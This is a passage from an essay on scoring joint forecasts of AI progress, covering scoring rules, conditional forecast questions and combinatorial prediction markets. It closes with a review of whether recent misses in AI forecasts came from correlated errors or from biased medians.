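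The energy and variogram scores are not much use with few outcomes. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts with errors just large enough for the log score to detect 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. When the forecasts wrongly left out positive correlations among all the variables, the energy and variogram scores detected the error only about a quarter of the time at best, averaged over problems of different sizes. They would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score.

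Larger errors are easier to find. In an example with solar power stations, Marcotte and colleagues removed all the correlations from a forecast, which cut the operator's profit by 2.3%. Both joint scores detected the error every time with 30 outcomes, while scoring each variable separately did no better than chance. For AI forecasts with few outcomes, the log score looks like the best choice when the forecaster can supply a density or a table of probabilities.

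### Conditional forecasts

Forecasting platforms already collect some judgements about dependence. In a Metaculus conditional pair, for example, forecasters give two probabilities for an event, one if a second event happens and one if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the second event happened, Metaculus can score only the forecast whose condition came true, so it cancels the other.

This is a problem because the dependence lies in the difference between the two answers. Suppose one forecaster gives fast algorithmic progress a 70% chance if compute growth is fast and 30% if it is slow. Another gives 70% in both cases. If compute growth turns out fast, both receive the same score, although only the first believes the two are dependent. A large set of pairs would distinguish the two forecasters, since the condition would fail in some. But if each condition has only a 5% chance, 100 questions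 leave about five conditional forecasts to score. Forecasters also have little reason to think hard about an answer that will probably not be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees apply the same idea to distant outcomes. Experts suggest nearer events that would change their forecast, and forecasters then estimate how likely each event is and how likely the distant outcome would be if it happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe this century a 10% chance, and 30% if some warning sign appears by 2030, which has a 20% chance. The probability without the warning sign must then be

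(0.10 - 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 5%.

If the forecaster gives another number, the answers contradict each other, and the organisers can see this without waiting until 2030. In 2030 they can score the forecast of the warning sign and ask whether the forecaster has moved to 30% or 5%. They will have to wait much longer to score the conditional probability of catastrophe.

### Markets in combinations of events

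A combinatorial prediction market lets people bet on how events are related. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed using such markets to estimate an entire joint distribution. Ordinary markets work badly when few people trade, so Hanson's design pays each trader according to how much their change to the market's probabilities improves its score.

Suppose the market gives fast algorithmic progress a 50% chance if compute growth is fast, and a trader raises this to 70%. Under a logarithmic rule, the trader gains ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, if both are fast, and loses ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, if compute growth is fast but algorithmic progress is slow. If compute growth is slow, the trader neither gains nor loses. A trader who believes the 70% figure expects to profit, but the expected profit shrinks in proportion to the chance of fast compute growth. If that chance is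 50%, the expected profit is half what it would be if fast compute growth were certain.

DAGGRE, a prediction market on foreign events, ran from September 2011 to May 2013. According to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016), it had about 300 users a month and about 100 claims at a time. Users could assume an answer to one question and edit the estimates for the others on that assumption. The market used a Bayesian network to update all its estimates, and according to Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, they stayed consistent with one another to within the computer's precision. SciCast, its successor for science and technology, was designed for about 1,000 claims and 3,000 users a month.

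A consistent joint distribution can still be wrong about the dependence. A hundred claims form 4,950 pairs, far more than 300 people are likely to consider carefully. If nobody has traded on a pair, its estimated dependence comes from the structure of the network and from trades on other pairs. The joint distribution also describes the market as a whole rather than any one trader, since a single conditional bet shows only that the trader disagrees with the current estimate. A combinatorial market could therefore supply a joint forecast for AI that can be tested against events, but it would not replace an interview about what one expert believes.

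### What AI's record shows

Recent AI forecasts have often missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting), AI researchers, company leaders and Todd. Most were too slow:

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
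|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
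| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

If the medians were unbiased and the errors independent, five misses would all fall on the same side one time in 16. If the errors were jointly normal and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would do so one time in three. The record therefore looks more like dependence than independence. There were exceptions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

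Biased medians could produce the same pattern, however. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *AI 2027* had overestimated much the same progress that superforecasters underestimated. The direction of a shared error therefore depends on the forecaster's medians as well as on how the quantities move together. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

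Todd's explanation includes both dependence and bias. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Uncertainty about the trend was a shared source of error in these forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave each trend a 50% chance, and expected two benchmark results to have independent errors within each trend but to both be two standard deviations higher under the faster one. The two results would then have a correlation of 0.5, so learning that one was high should have raised the forecast for the other.

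Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Many follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster applies the same wrong rule to several benchmarks, the errors will be correlated. The forecaster's beliefs about those benchmarks will still be uncorrelated if the forecaster was certain of the rule and thought the remaining uncertainties were independent.

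Adding more questions from the same 18 months would not distinguish between these explanations. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 errors is about as uncertain as the average of two independent ones. The fast trend continued throughout the period all the questions cover, and nobody can observe how they would have resolved had it stopped.

The published medians also don't show whether a forecaster was thinking about a shared trend or choosing a middle value for each question separately. Either approach could have produced Todd's 32% for FrontierMath. To tell them apart, someone would have had to ask in 2025 how a FrontierMath score of 60% would change the forecast for programming or revenue.
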